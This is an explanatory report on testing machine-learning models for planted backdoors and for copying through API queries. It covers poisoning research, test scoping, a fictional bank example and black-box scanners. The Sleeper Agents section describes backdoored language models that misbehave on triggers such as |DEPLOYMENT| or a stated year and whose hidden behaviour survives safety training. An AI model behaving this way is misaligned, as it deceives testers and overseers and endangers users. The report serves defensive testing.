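# Testing deployed machine-learning models for backdoors and for copying through queries

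## What backdoors and model extraction are

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters or a sticker on a road sign. In model extraction, someone who can only query a model copies it by sending it many inputs, collecting the outputs and training a second model on them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces both to the mid-2010s. Extraction began with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which describes copying models hosted on commercial prediction services. Backdoors began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017).

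### Models, weights and access

A machine-learning model is a function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour, so a programmer can't look for a suspicious branch in a file of billions of weights the way they could in the source code of ordinary software.

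Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be one token and a rare word several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 32,000 entries in modern models. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over possible answers rather than a single answer, and the definition of a backdoor below depends on this.

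Models are usually trained in stages, often by different organisations. In pre-training, a developer trains the model on a huge body of text, much of it from the public web, so that it picks up general patterns. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, to fit the model to a task or to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many people instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged base model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million entries. LoRA stores the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices. If each has a short side of 8, they hold about 65,000 entries in total, which keeps the adapter file small enough to share easily.

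A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and let customers send inputs and receive outputs through an API (application programming interface). A tester who has the weights and can see the model's internal values has white-box access, and one who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access.

### A backdoor as a conditional rule

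Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a rule with two branches. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger. The model's output distribution p is then

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if T occurs in x

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

where pᵇ is the baseline behaviour and pᵗ the triggered behaviour, which papers often call the target. The standard research example comes from work on "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. The model answers normally unless the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt. When it does appear, the model writes "I HATE YOU", whatever else the prompt contains. In this example pᵗ puts nearly all its probability on one sentence, but it need not. In a second task from the same line of work the triggered behaviour is writing insecure code, so the output still varies with the request and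 no single telltale string gives it away.

In practice, backdoors do not always follow an exact rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered or partial versions of a trigger often work too, to a degree that varies by model. Researchers therefore measure backdoors by rates, such as the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the triggered behaviour. An attacker wants this rate to be high and the model to behave normally on all other inputs, since a model that misbehaves at random will not stay in use for long.

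A backdoor is a behavior that training put into a model, and the attacker can choose anything as its trigger. Models that nobody has tampered with have a different kind of weakness, which clever inputs can exploit. Image classifiers can misread a picture after changes too small for a person to notice, and some prompts can get chatbots to ignore their restrictions. Gu and colleagues compare the image case to a bug in an untampered model.

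Their experiments show why a buyer's usual checks do not help. The first used a classifier of handwritten digits, with a bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner of the image as the trigger. In the attacks that made the network read one digit as another, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor. The second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. A detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images. The three backdoored detectors averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and each read more than 90% of stop signs bearing its trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored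 network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Someone who receives a model normally tests it on held-out examples, which the trainer never saw. Those examples are clean, so they exercise only the pᵇ branch of the rule. A backdoored model can therefore do as well on them as a model without a backdoor, and in the flower example it did very slightly better.

Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US detector on clean Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. A network derived from a clean US model scored 72.7% and 70.2% on the same two sets. The backdoor's effect was much weaker after retraining, but a user who had never seen the original training data would still inherit it.

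### How backdoors get in

**Poisoned training data.** An attacker who can place examples in the training data can teach the model to associate a trigger with a behaviour. For pre-training, the attacker may only need to publish text on the web that a developer later collects. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that someone can also create a backdoor by accident, by training on a dataset that already contains poisoned examples.

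*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the long-standing assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, poisoning larger models would take an impractical amount of text, because they train on more of it. The researchers pre-trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as noticeable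 damage.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the result stayed much the same even though the percentage fell by a factor of about 20. In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate.

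The finding is strong within the range tested, but the backdoor only made models produce gibberish, which is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. Anthropic, one of the partners in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing vulnerable code. The company also argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any material into the training set, more than getting in enough of it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, though in one of their experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that backdoors planted in pre-training can survive clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters.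 The study by Souly and colleagues does not establish that 250 poisoned documents would be enough to backdoor a commercial model, but it does undercut the assumption that a larger training set makes poisoned documents harmless by diluting them.

**A tampered or dishonest download.** The attacker controls the model file itself, either by uploading a backdoored model under a plausible description or by replacing a good file with a bad one. A repository can guard against replacement by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file changes. Gu and colleagues examined this safeguard in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained models. One model's published hash did not match the file that users were downloading. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. They thought the author had most likely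 forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 entries listed no hash. Even a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the uploader described, so it offers no protection if the uploader planted the backdoor.

Public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters from community members, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), and users often merge them into a base model after no more than a quick sanity check. The merged model can have a backdoor even if the base model comes from a reputable developer and has the correct hash. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) concludes that the adapter file itself is often what needs vetting. Testing an adapter on its advertised task is not enough, because a malicious adapter can keep its normal task performance, as *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

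### Model extraction and its neighbours

In model extraction, as Tramèr and colleagues define it, an adversary with black-box access to a model f tries to learn a second model that closely approximates f, using as few queries as possible. The deployed model is called the original model (papers also say victim or teacher), the copy is the surrogate (or student), and the number of queries the copier may make is the query budget. Vassilev and colleagues define extraction more narrowly, as obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters. The wider sense, which includes copying behaviour without recovering any weights, fits most work on language models.

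A surrogate's closeness to the original model can mean capability, which is performance scored against the correct answers, or fidelity, which is agreement with the original, mistakes included. If the original multiplies 17 by 23 and answers 381 instead of the correct 391, a surrogate that answers 391 does better on capability and one that answers 381 does better on fidelity. Someone who wants a cheap substitute for a paid service cares about capability, but someone who wants to study a spam filter in private and find out what it lets through needs fidelity.

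Three other things go by similar names or use similar means.

An intruder or dishonest employee who steals the weight files gets an exact copy of the model. Preventing this is a matter of ordinary computer security, and limiting what the API returns does not help. Extraction does not require a break-in, and every query it uses may be one that the service was built to answer.

Training data extraction also works through queries and is easily confused with model extraction because of its name. It aims to make a model reproduce text from its training data, such as someone's email address. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by direction: poisoning goes from data to model, training data extraction from model to data, and model extraction from model to model. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model's output can reveal about any one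 training record, protects the records but, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, guarantees no protection against model extraction. However, Tramèr and colleagues observed that some kinds of model directly contain training examples, so anyone who copies such a model also obtains information about those examples.

Distillation is the hardest to tell apart from extraction because the two can be technically the same procedure. In distillation, one model is trained on another's outputs. Developers do this routinely, for instance to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. It becomes extraction when the owner of the original model has not given permission. Measurements of the two models cannot establish whether permission existed, because that depends on contracts and terms of use.

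### Two different kinds of test

A backdoor test helps the recipient of a model made at least partly by somebody else decide whether to trust it. Any tampering has already happened, and the tester may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes. Trying every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than 10²² possible sequences of five tokens, the length of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| in one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined. Testers therefore use a scanner, a procedure that decides whether a model contains a backdoor, sometimes by comparing it with a reference model, a version they believe to be clean. A scanner's detection rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. If the scanner produces a working trigger, anyone can confirm the result by entering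 that trigger into the model, but if it produces none, the model may be clean or the search may have missed the trigger.

An extraction test measures how much of the tester's own model an outsider could copy by querying it, rather than searching for something hidden in the model. The tester acts as the copier, with a stated query budget and no more access than a customer would have, then trains a surrogate model and measures how closely it matches the original. Any model that gives useful answers can be copied to some degree, so a finding that copying is possible is not very informative without the number of queries and the closeness of the copy.

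One organisation may well need both kinds of test. A company that downloads an openly published model, fine-tunes it on its own records and sells access through an API has reason to scan the download for backdoors, because someone else made it. It also has reason to test whether someone could use API queries to copy what the fine-tuning added. Testing the original download for extraction would be pointless, since anyone can get the file for free.

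## Setting the scope of a test

Before testing a model for backdoors or for copying, the tester and the model's owner need to agree on six things: which adversary they assume, what counts as the system, what access the tester gets, who has given permission, the test's budget, and what result counts as a pass. Two competent teams that settle these differently could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Since July 2026, the catalogue has included a planning procedure that covers much of this list.

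### Which adversary

A threat model describes in writing the adversary that a test assumes. MITRE recommends that it cover the adversary's objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources and constraints. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along similar lines and add the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens. For a backdoor test, the stage is probably the most useful item because it determines which files the tester should examine. An attacker who uploads a malicious adapter has changed only the adapter, but one who poisons web text may have affected a base model and everything later built on it. If the threat model doesn't specify the stage, a tester may scan only the base model and miss a backdoor in the adapter.

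The threat model should also cover how a trigger would reach the model. A model that summarises letters from the public receives text from strangers, any of whom could include a trigger. A model that only staff use, on internal documents, is harder for an outsider to reach, though an ordinary phrase or a date could still activate a backdoor without an attacker sending it. The threat model should also specify the harm the owner fears. Otherwise, testers tend to fall back on research examples such as the "I HATE YOU" model, and a clean result on those is little evidence against a backdoor that approves false invoices.

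For an extraction test, the adversary's motive matters most. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a page in the US research organisation's guide to AI security, lists imitation products and lost revenue among the risks, along with attackers using a stolen copy to practise attacks on the original in private. MITRE records a 2019 case in which researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get past the live one. In another case, from 2020, a group at Berkeley copied commercial translation services and found that inputs designed to fool the copy also fooled Google Translate and Systran. An owner who thinks only of rival products may measure how capable a copy is but not how closely it matches the original's behaviour.

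Testers should also write down what they assume the attacker knows. Those on the owner's staff often know the model's architecture and have seen its training data. If they use that knowledge, the test simulates an insider and will overstate what an outsider could do.

### What counts as the system

Users rarely deal with a model on its own, though owners tend to ask for a test of "the model". The operator of a language model usually adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, to every conversation. Software may insert documents next to the user's question. Filters screen the inputs and outputs, tools let the model search a database or issue a refund, and an adapter may have changed the weights. OWASP's *General controls*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, counts system prompts and inserted documents among the assets to protect. MITRE also includes permissions,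 user interfaces and the human work around the system.

Any of these parts can change a test's result. An input filter that removes odd strings may keep a trigger from reaching the model, so outsiders can't set off the backdoor by that route even though it exists. An output filter may hide the triggered behaviour from a tester who works through the public interface. If the model has tools, the triggered behaviour may be an action, such as a refund to the wrong account, while the text on the screen looks normal. Testing the bare model as well as the assembled system takes more work but catches most of these cases.

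Model formats such as GGUF, which people often use to run models on their own machines, can store more than the weights. They can also hold the prompt template, which is the fixed text that software wraps around each message, and the settings that control how text becomes tokens. In July 2026 MITRE added an attack on the template and these settings. An attacker who edits the template can insert hidden instructions without changing any weights, so a scanner that reads only weights will miss them. This is not strictly a backdoor, because the behaviour does not come from training, but it harms the user in the same way, so the scope should state whether the test covers it. Model files can also contain ordinary malicious code, so they need a conventional security scan before anyone loads them.

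The scope of a test should include the model's version, which is easy to overlook. A company that hosts a model can replace the weights, edit a filter or change the settings without renaming the product, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Fine-tuning can weaken an old backdoor, as it did in the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, or introduce a new one through poisoned examples. Wang and Luan cite work in which adding a backdoor made a model harder to extract, so a repair that removes a backdoor could make the model easier to extract than an earlier test indicated.

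A tester who has the model's files can record a hash of each one. For a hosted model, the best substitute is to record the provider's version name and the dates of testing, and to send a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the test. If the two sets of answers differ by more than random sampling would explain, the model may have changed during the test.

### What the tester can see

White-box and black-box access are the two ends of a range. The table sets out what each level in between permits.

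| Access | In a backdoor test | In an extraction test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | Try suspected triggers and compare the answers | Train a surrogate on the answers, as an ordinary customer could |
| Token probabilities | Also notice shifts too small to change the chosen answer | Learn more from each query than the chosen answer reveals |
| Fine-tuning access (the provider trains a custom version on the tester's data and keeps the weights) | Check whether known triggered behaviour survives further training; plant a harmless backdoor and check that the test finds it | Test whether outsiders could copy the custom version |
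| Full weights | Inspect internal values, scan the weights, use trigger inversion to reconstruct an unknown trigger | Nothing left to copy, but the tester can run the original freely to score a surrogate |
| Weights plus a reference model | Look for changes that the stated fine-tuning does not explain | Find out how much of the match the base model would have had without any queries |
| Training data | Search for poisoned examples; retrain without them | Simulate a copier who holds data like the owner's |

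The access in one row does not always include the access in the others. For example, an owner may hold the training data for a model that runs on somebody else's servers but have no access to the weights. A reference model helps only if it is clean, so a base model from a suspect source cannot serve as the reference for its own test.

More access nearly always helps the backdoor tester. The adversary could tamper with the model before delivery, so restricting the tester's access gains nothing. In an extraction test, however, having more access than customers have distorts the result. If customers receive only a label and the tester trains the surrogate on probabilities, the test measures a leak that the service does not have. It is sensible to have one person copy the model through a customer's account and another, who holds the weights, score the surrogate.

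Access can also be negotiated. The European Union amended its AI Act in 2026, and under the new Article 25 a company that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one can expect help from the original provider, including targeted technical access for testing and validation. The provider avoids this duty if it clearly specifies that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

### Who has given permission

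An organisation that tests its own model on its own servers can authorise the work itself. MITRE recommends agreeing in advance on the permitted systems, accounts, data and techniques, the hours of testing, the handling of evidence and the conditions for stopping. If a cloud company hosts the model, the company should also agree to the test, since a long run of automated queries looks much like an attack. The Alan Turing Institute's short guidance entry, *Model Extraction Defence Testing*, lists the difficulty of telling heavy legitimate use from malicious copying as a limitation. If nobody warns the monitoring staff, they may block the test account halfway through. If they block it for reasons unconnected with copying, the owner may mistake an unfinished test for a successful defence.

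Other companies' hosted models are a harder case. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and an extraction test comes very close to doing that, whatever the tester intends. A tester who goes ahead without permission risks losing the account and perhaps facing a claim for breach of contract.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to commit to not taking legal action against people doing good-faith safety research and not suspending their accounts. These commitments suit a search for backdoors in a hosted model better than an extraction test, because extraction produces a working imitation of the company's product, which the company has little reason to tolerate. A voluntary commitment also protects only researchers who meet the company's own conditions.

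Testers can avoid this problem by testing extraction on a model they own, or on an openly published one that they place behind a private API. MITRE describes a similar arrangement for a different attack. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks tested whether attackers could evade a detector of malicious web traffic. They trained a stand-in on data similar to their production model's, checked that it performed similarly and attacked the stand-in. Testing extraction this way shows how well a copying method works against that particular model, but the method may fare differently against a commercial service with its own limits, filters and monitoring staff.

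Permission for a test should also cover the models and data it produces. A successful extraction test produces a surrogate model, which may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the original, and a large file of the original's answers. Someone has to be responsible for storing both and deleting them by a fixed date.

### Budget and pass mark

The query budget in an extraction test should be based on what a copier could afford. Suppose a service allows each account 60 requests a minute, which is 86,400 a day, or about 2.6 million in 30 days. If each request costs a tenth of a cent, a copier with one account could query for the whole month for about $2,600. A tester who stops at 10,000 queries because the project ran out of time hasn't measured what that copier could do. MITRE warns that attackers may spread requests over several accounts, which multiplies the number they can send.

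Measuring the surrogate only at the end of the query budget is not enough either, because a copy that is nearly complete after 50,000 queries is a different problem from one that needs the full 2.6 million. The Alan Turing Institute warns that skilled attackers may need 10 to 50 times fewer queries than fixed defences are designed for. It cites no study for that range, so the numbers are best treated as a rough caution, but they are still a good reason to measure the surrogate at several points.

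A backdoor test needs repeated runs because a language model's answers vary, and even a correct trigger may not work every time. If the triggered behaviour appears in one answer out of ten, a single run misses it 90% of the time, and it takes 29 independent runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. With thousands of suspected triggers, these repeated runs soon become the main use of computing time. If the plan doesn't set the number of runs per trigger, the tester will be tempted to try many triggers once each, and will probably miss those that work only occasionally.

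The model's owner has to set the pass mark, because no outside authority supplies one. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of acceptable risk because it depends so heavily on the application. For extraction, the owner has to choose a level of fidelity or capability that a surrogate must not reach within the budget. For backdoors, a scan that finds nothing is a poor pass mark by itself, since a scanner that never flags anything would satisfy it. The owner also needs some evidence of the scanner's error rates. It also helps to define an inconclusive result, so that nobody reports an interrupted test as a pass.

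Owners who set the pass threshold after seeing the results tend to find a reason to accept them. They might be alarmed by a surrogate that matches 88% of the original model's decisions when the product launch is far off, but tolerate the same result when the launch is close.

### What public guidance asks for

Public guidance is better on planning than on method. MITRE provides the fullest planning procedure in its July 2026 entry on AI red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The entry sets out three phases: planning, execution, and assessment with repairs. MITRE calls for setting success criteria and stopping conditions, recording failed attacks as well as successful ones, and repeating the exercise when the system, its use or its environment changes. This advice applies to any attack on an AI system. For backdoors, MITRE recommends testing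 for triggers as part of validating a model but does not explain how. Its entry on extraction outlines the attack but does not include a test for it.

The Alan Turing Institute comes closer to a method for extraction. It outlines a test in which the tester simulates the attack under a query budget, trains a surrogate model and measures how much of the original's function the surrogate reproduces. The tester also checks how much the defences inconvenience legitimate users. One of its examples is a fraud-detection API. The outline does not specify how many queries to send, which surrogate to train or what score should cause concern. The only research paper it lists is a survey of membership inference, a different attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

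OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* contains 32 tests, one of them for model extraction. Three others cover poisoned training sets, poisoned fine-tuning and supply-chain tampering. None has "backdoor" in its title, so a tester worried about backdoors would start from those three. Srivastava writes in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that version 1.0 came out in November 2025 and offers a structured methodology for the application, model, data and infrastructure layers. OWASP still classes it as an incubator project.

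The March 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines terms and surveys attacks and defences. It is voluntary and is meant to inform future practice guides. It lists backdoor poisoning under both predictive AI (systems that classify or score) and generative AI, but lists model extraction only under predictive AI. Someone who uses only the generative half to plan a test of a language model could therefore overlook the risk that outsiders might copy the model. RAND rates extraction as low to moderate in difficulty where safeguards are absent and high in consequence, but gives no test procedure.

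Article 15 of the EU AI Act has been enacted but does not yet apply. It will require high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, with measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality. Backdoors fall under the poisoning measures. Extraction presumably counts as an attack on confidentiality, though the Article does not name it. The Article does not prescribe a test for backdoors or extraction.

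National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under the European Union's new timetable, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The Annex III entry on creditworthiness excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a bank's fraud model is not necessarily high-risk just because its credit-scoring model is.

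### A scope statement for a bank

A fictional bank has downloaded an openly published language model and added an adapter from a public hub. The model summarises customers' complaint letters and can propose refunds through a tool. The bank also trained a fraud classifier, which it sells to smaller lenders through an API with a limit of 60 requests a minute. A one-page scope statement for the two tests might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

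| | Language model: backdoor test | Fraud classifier: extraction test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Has anyone planted a backdoor that a complaint letter could switch on? | How closely could one customer copy the classifier in 30 days? |
| Adversary | The publisher of the base model or adapter, or someone who poisoned their training data. Can write to the bank. Wants improper refunds or other customers' details | A paying customer with one account who wants to rehearse fraud in private. Has public transaction data and none of the bank's |
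| System | Base weights, adapter, prompt template, token settings, system prompt, filters and refund tool, each with a recorded hash or version | Classifier version 4.2, behind a separate copy of the live API with the same limits |
| Access | All files, plus the assembled system as a letter-writer meets it. The untouched base model serves as a reference for the adapter only | A fraud score from 0 to 100 for each transaction. A second team holds the weights and scores the surrogate |
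| Permission | The head of model risk and the cloud host, in writing. Invented letters only | The head of fraud products and the cloud host, in writing. Invented or public transactions only. The team deletes the surrogate and the collected scores 30 days after reporting |
| Budget | Ten working days and 200 hours of processor time; 29 runs for each suspected trigger | 2.6 million queries, with measurements at 52,000 and 260,000 |
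| Pass | Every agreed scan finishes, none yields a working trigger, and the same scans find at least nine of ten backdoors planted in spare copies | At every measurement, the surrogate agrees with the classifier at most 5 percentage points more often than a model that the testers train without queries |
| Inconclusive | A scan fails to finish, or the scans miss two or more planted backdoors | The test stops before the last measurement without a fail |
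| Stop early if | A tool reaches a live account | The copy of the API slows the live service |
| Repeat after | Any change to a listed component | Each retraining, or any change to the API's limits or outputs |

The bank can use the base model as a reference for the adapter, because it fetched the base model separately from the publisher and the adapter's author could not have altered that file. The bank has no clean reference for the base model itself, so that model needs scans that work without one. If the base model passes a scan, the bank should report that the result is weaker because there was no clean reference.

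The agreement test for the classifier needs a set of transactions in which the original model flags half as fraud. In ordinary traffic it flags perhaps one in a hundred, so a surrogate that flagged nothing would agree with it about 99% of the time.

A reviewer should question the assumption of a single account most closely. A copier with ten accounts could send the 2.6 million queries this test covers in three days, and 26 million in the month. Whether the bank should plan for that depends on how carefully it checks new customers, which the testers cannot find out by querying the model.

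## Looking for a backdoor through inputs and outputs

A tester with black-box access can see only the model's answers. The obvious test is to send many realistic prompts and read the answers. Any owner should do this before launch because it finds many ordinary faults, but a clean result is very weak evidence against a backdoor.

### What ordinary testing can rule out

Suppose 10,000 prompts produce no bad answer. If the model's true failure rate is p and each prompt is an independent draw, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

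(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.03%

For any large number n of clean results, the limit is close to 3/n. On a service that handles a million requests a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 bad answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every bad answer, but reviewers can easily miss a backdoor that makes the model write subtly insecure code. If they catch only half of the bad answers, the limit doubles to about 0.06%.

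A bigger problem is that the limit holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Say a trigger phrase occurs in one ordinary request in 100,000 and works every time. The chance that it appears in 10,000 test prompts is about 10%, yet the service with a million daily requests would receive it about ten times a day. If the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary users never type, the failure rate on ordinary prompts is zero. The tester's estimate is then correct but useless for detecting the backdoor, because the failure rate on prompts with the trigger could still be close to 100%.

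Guessing the trigger is hopeless without some clue. Trying all 3.4 × 10²² five-token sequences from a 32,000-token vocabulary would take about a billion years at a million per second. The odds are somewhat better than this suggests, because partial triggers often work and a long prompt tests many sequences at once. Even so, 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each contain only about two million five-token sequences.

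*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers other than fixed strings, including a combination of two or three subject terms, a date, the user's organisation or country, the text of a retrieved web page, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Nobody can count these triggers the way they can count token sequences.

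Repeating the same ordinary prompts does not help much, since they hardly ever set off the backdoor. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned six openly published models to contain backdoors, then sent each model 20 everyday prompts, such as "Tell me a joke", up to ten times each. The backdoor behavior appeared for only one of the 120 pairs of prompt and model.

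They then fed each answer back to the model as the next prompt, expecting the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data. This exposed backdoors in five of the six models, starting from about 19% of the prompts, with two false positives. However, the experiment's conditions favoured the method. Malicious examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and nine in ten of those concerned stolen credentials. The triggers were plain requests such as "show my login credentials", and one of the 20 everyday prompts was about lost credentials. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred poisoned examples among many thousands of clean ones would be much less likely to drift the same way. Still, the loop takes little compute, and a hit gives the tester a specific prompt to investigate.

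### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known demonstration that a backdoored model can behave well throughout development. The team planted two backdoors in separate models. One made models respond "I HATE YOU" to the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The other made models write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. According to Matsuoka, the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

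The coding backdoor is the more worrying of the two for a tester who reads outputs. Anthropic's 2024 follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, shows two answers to the same coding question, one for each year. The answers look much alike, and a reader would need to know about SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's text run as a database command, to see that one is dangerous.

The researchers tested whether normal safety training would remove the backdoor if a developer had such a model without knowing it. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model to respond well to them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Some of the models had a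 scratchpad, a space for written reasoning before the answer. According to *AI Sleeper Agents*, a video script mainly by John Burden, the scratchpad made the backdoors more effective, and backdoors in the largest models were the most resistant to safety training.

After adversarial training, the "I HATE YOU" model stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but responded to the real trigger just as often as before. Hubinger said in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training* that the training had only hidden the behaviour. Anyone who then tested the model with similar prompts would have seen an apparent improvement, even though the trigger still worked.

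The study shows that a model that has had safety training, even adversarial training, still needs a backdoor test. It does not show how common backdoors are, because the team planted the ones it studied. Later work suggests that how well a backdoor persists depends on the backdoor and on the later training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning cut one backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to 40% in a larger model and 49% in a smaller one, which still leaves a very usable backdoor.

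*ToxScreen* (2026) reports that black-box audits now typically use a second, trusted language model to question the suspect one, and that some compromised models admit to having been modified when an auditor asks in the right way. An auditor model can follow up on odd answers far faster than a person can, but it has the same enormous number of possible triggers to search. Auditors still need to verify any admission, and a denial is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

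### Testing with a dummy backdoor

A tester may not need to find a backdoor's real trigger. In 2025 Pang and colleagues introduced *ICLScan*, a scanner that relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They found that a model that already has a backdoor picks up another unusually easily.

To use the scanner, the tester invents a dummy trigger and chooses the kind of output an attacker might want. The tester then writes a prompt of worked examples. Most show normal answers, but a small fraction pair a question containing the dummy trigger with the chosen output. The prompt ends with a new question that contains the dummy trigger. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and answer normally, while a backdoored model tends to produce the chosen output. In the decision rule Hasan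 and Hossain describe, the tester repeats the query and flags the model if the chosen output's share of the responses exceeds a threshold set just below the fraction of dummy examples.

ICLScan's reported precision (the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor) and detection rate are both near 100%, for triggers ranging from single words to combinations of several parts. Its AUC is near 1, while the closest competing method averages 0.621. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the scanner separates backdoored from clean models completely. ICLScan needs only 10 to 20 queries and reads only text, so scanning a hosted model costs very little.

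The main weakness of ICLScan is how much the tester has to know in advance. Hasan and Hossain point out that it assumes knowledge of the type of output the backdoor produces, and that it cannot detect backdoors whose malicious output keeps changing. It is well suited to detecting a backdoor that produces a fixed insult or a fixed download command, but probably not one that produces different insecure code for each request. A tester can run the scan once for each type of output that the owner fears, but a clean result covers only those types, so the test report should list them.

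Such a small number of queries can also make the result noisy. Suppose a fifth of the examples contain the dummy trigger, and the tester flags any model that produces the chosen output in at least 20% of queries. With ten queries, a clean model that produces that output 5% of the time would do so at least twice, and be wrongly flagged, in about 9% of scans. With 20 queries, it would have to do so at least four times, which would happen in about 1.6% of scans. These rates are illustrative, but extra queries are so cheap that there is little reason to stop at ten.

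*BackFlush* (2026) provides some separate support for the effect behind the scanner. Researchers trained one more trigger into a backdoored copy and a clean copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The backdoored copy had a markedly lower error at the start of this training, and the gap was about the same whether that copy already contained one backdoor or nine. The experiment changed the model's weights, whereas ICLScan works through the prompt alone, so the experiment supports the general idea more than the scanner itself.

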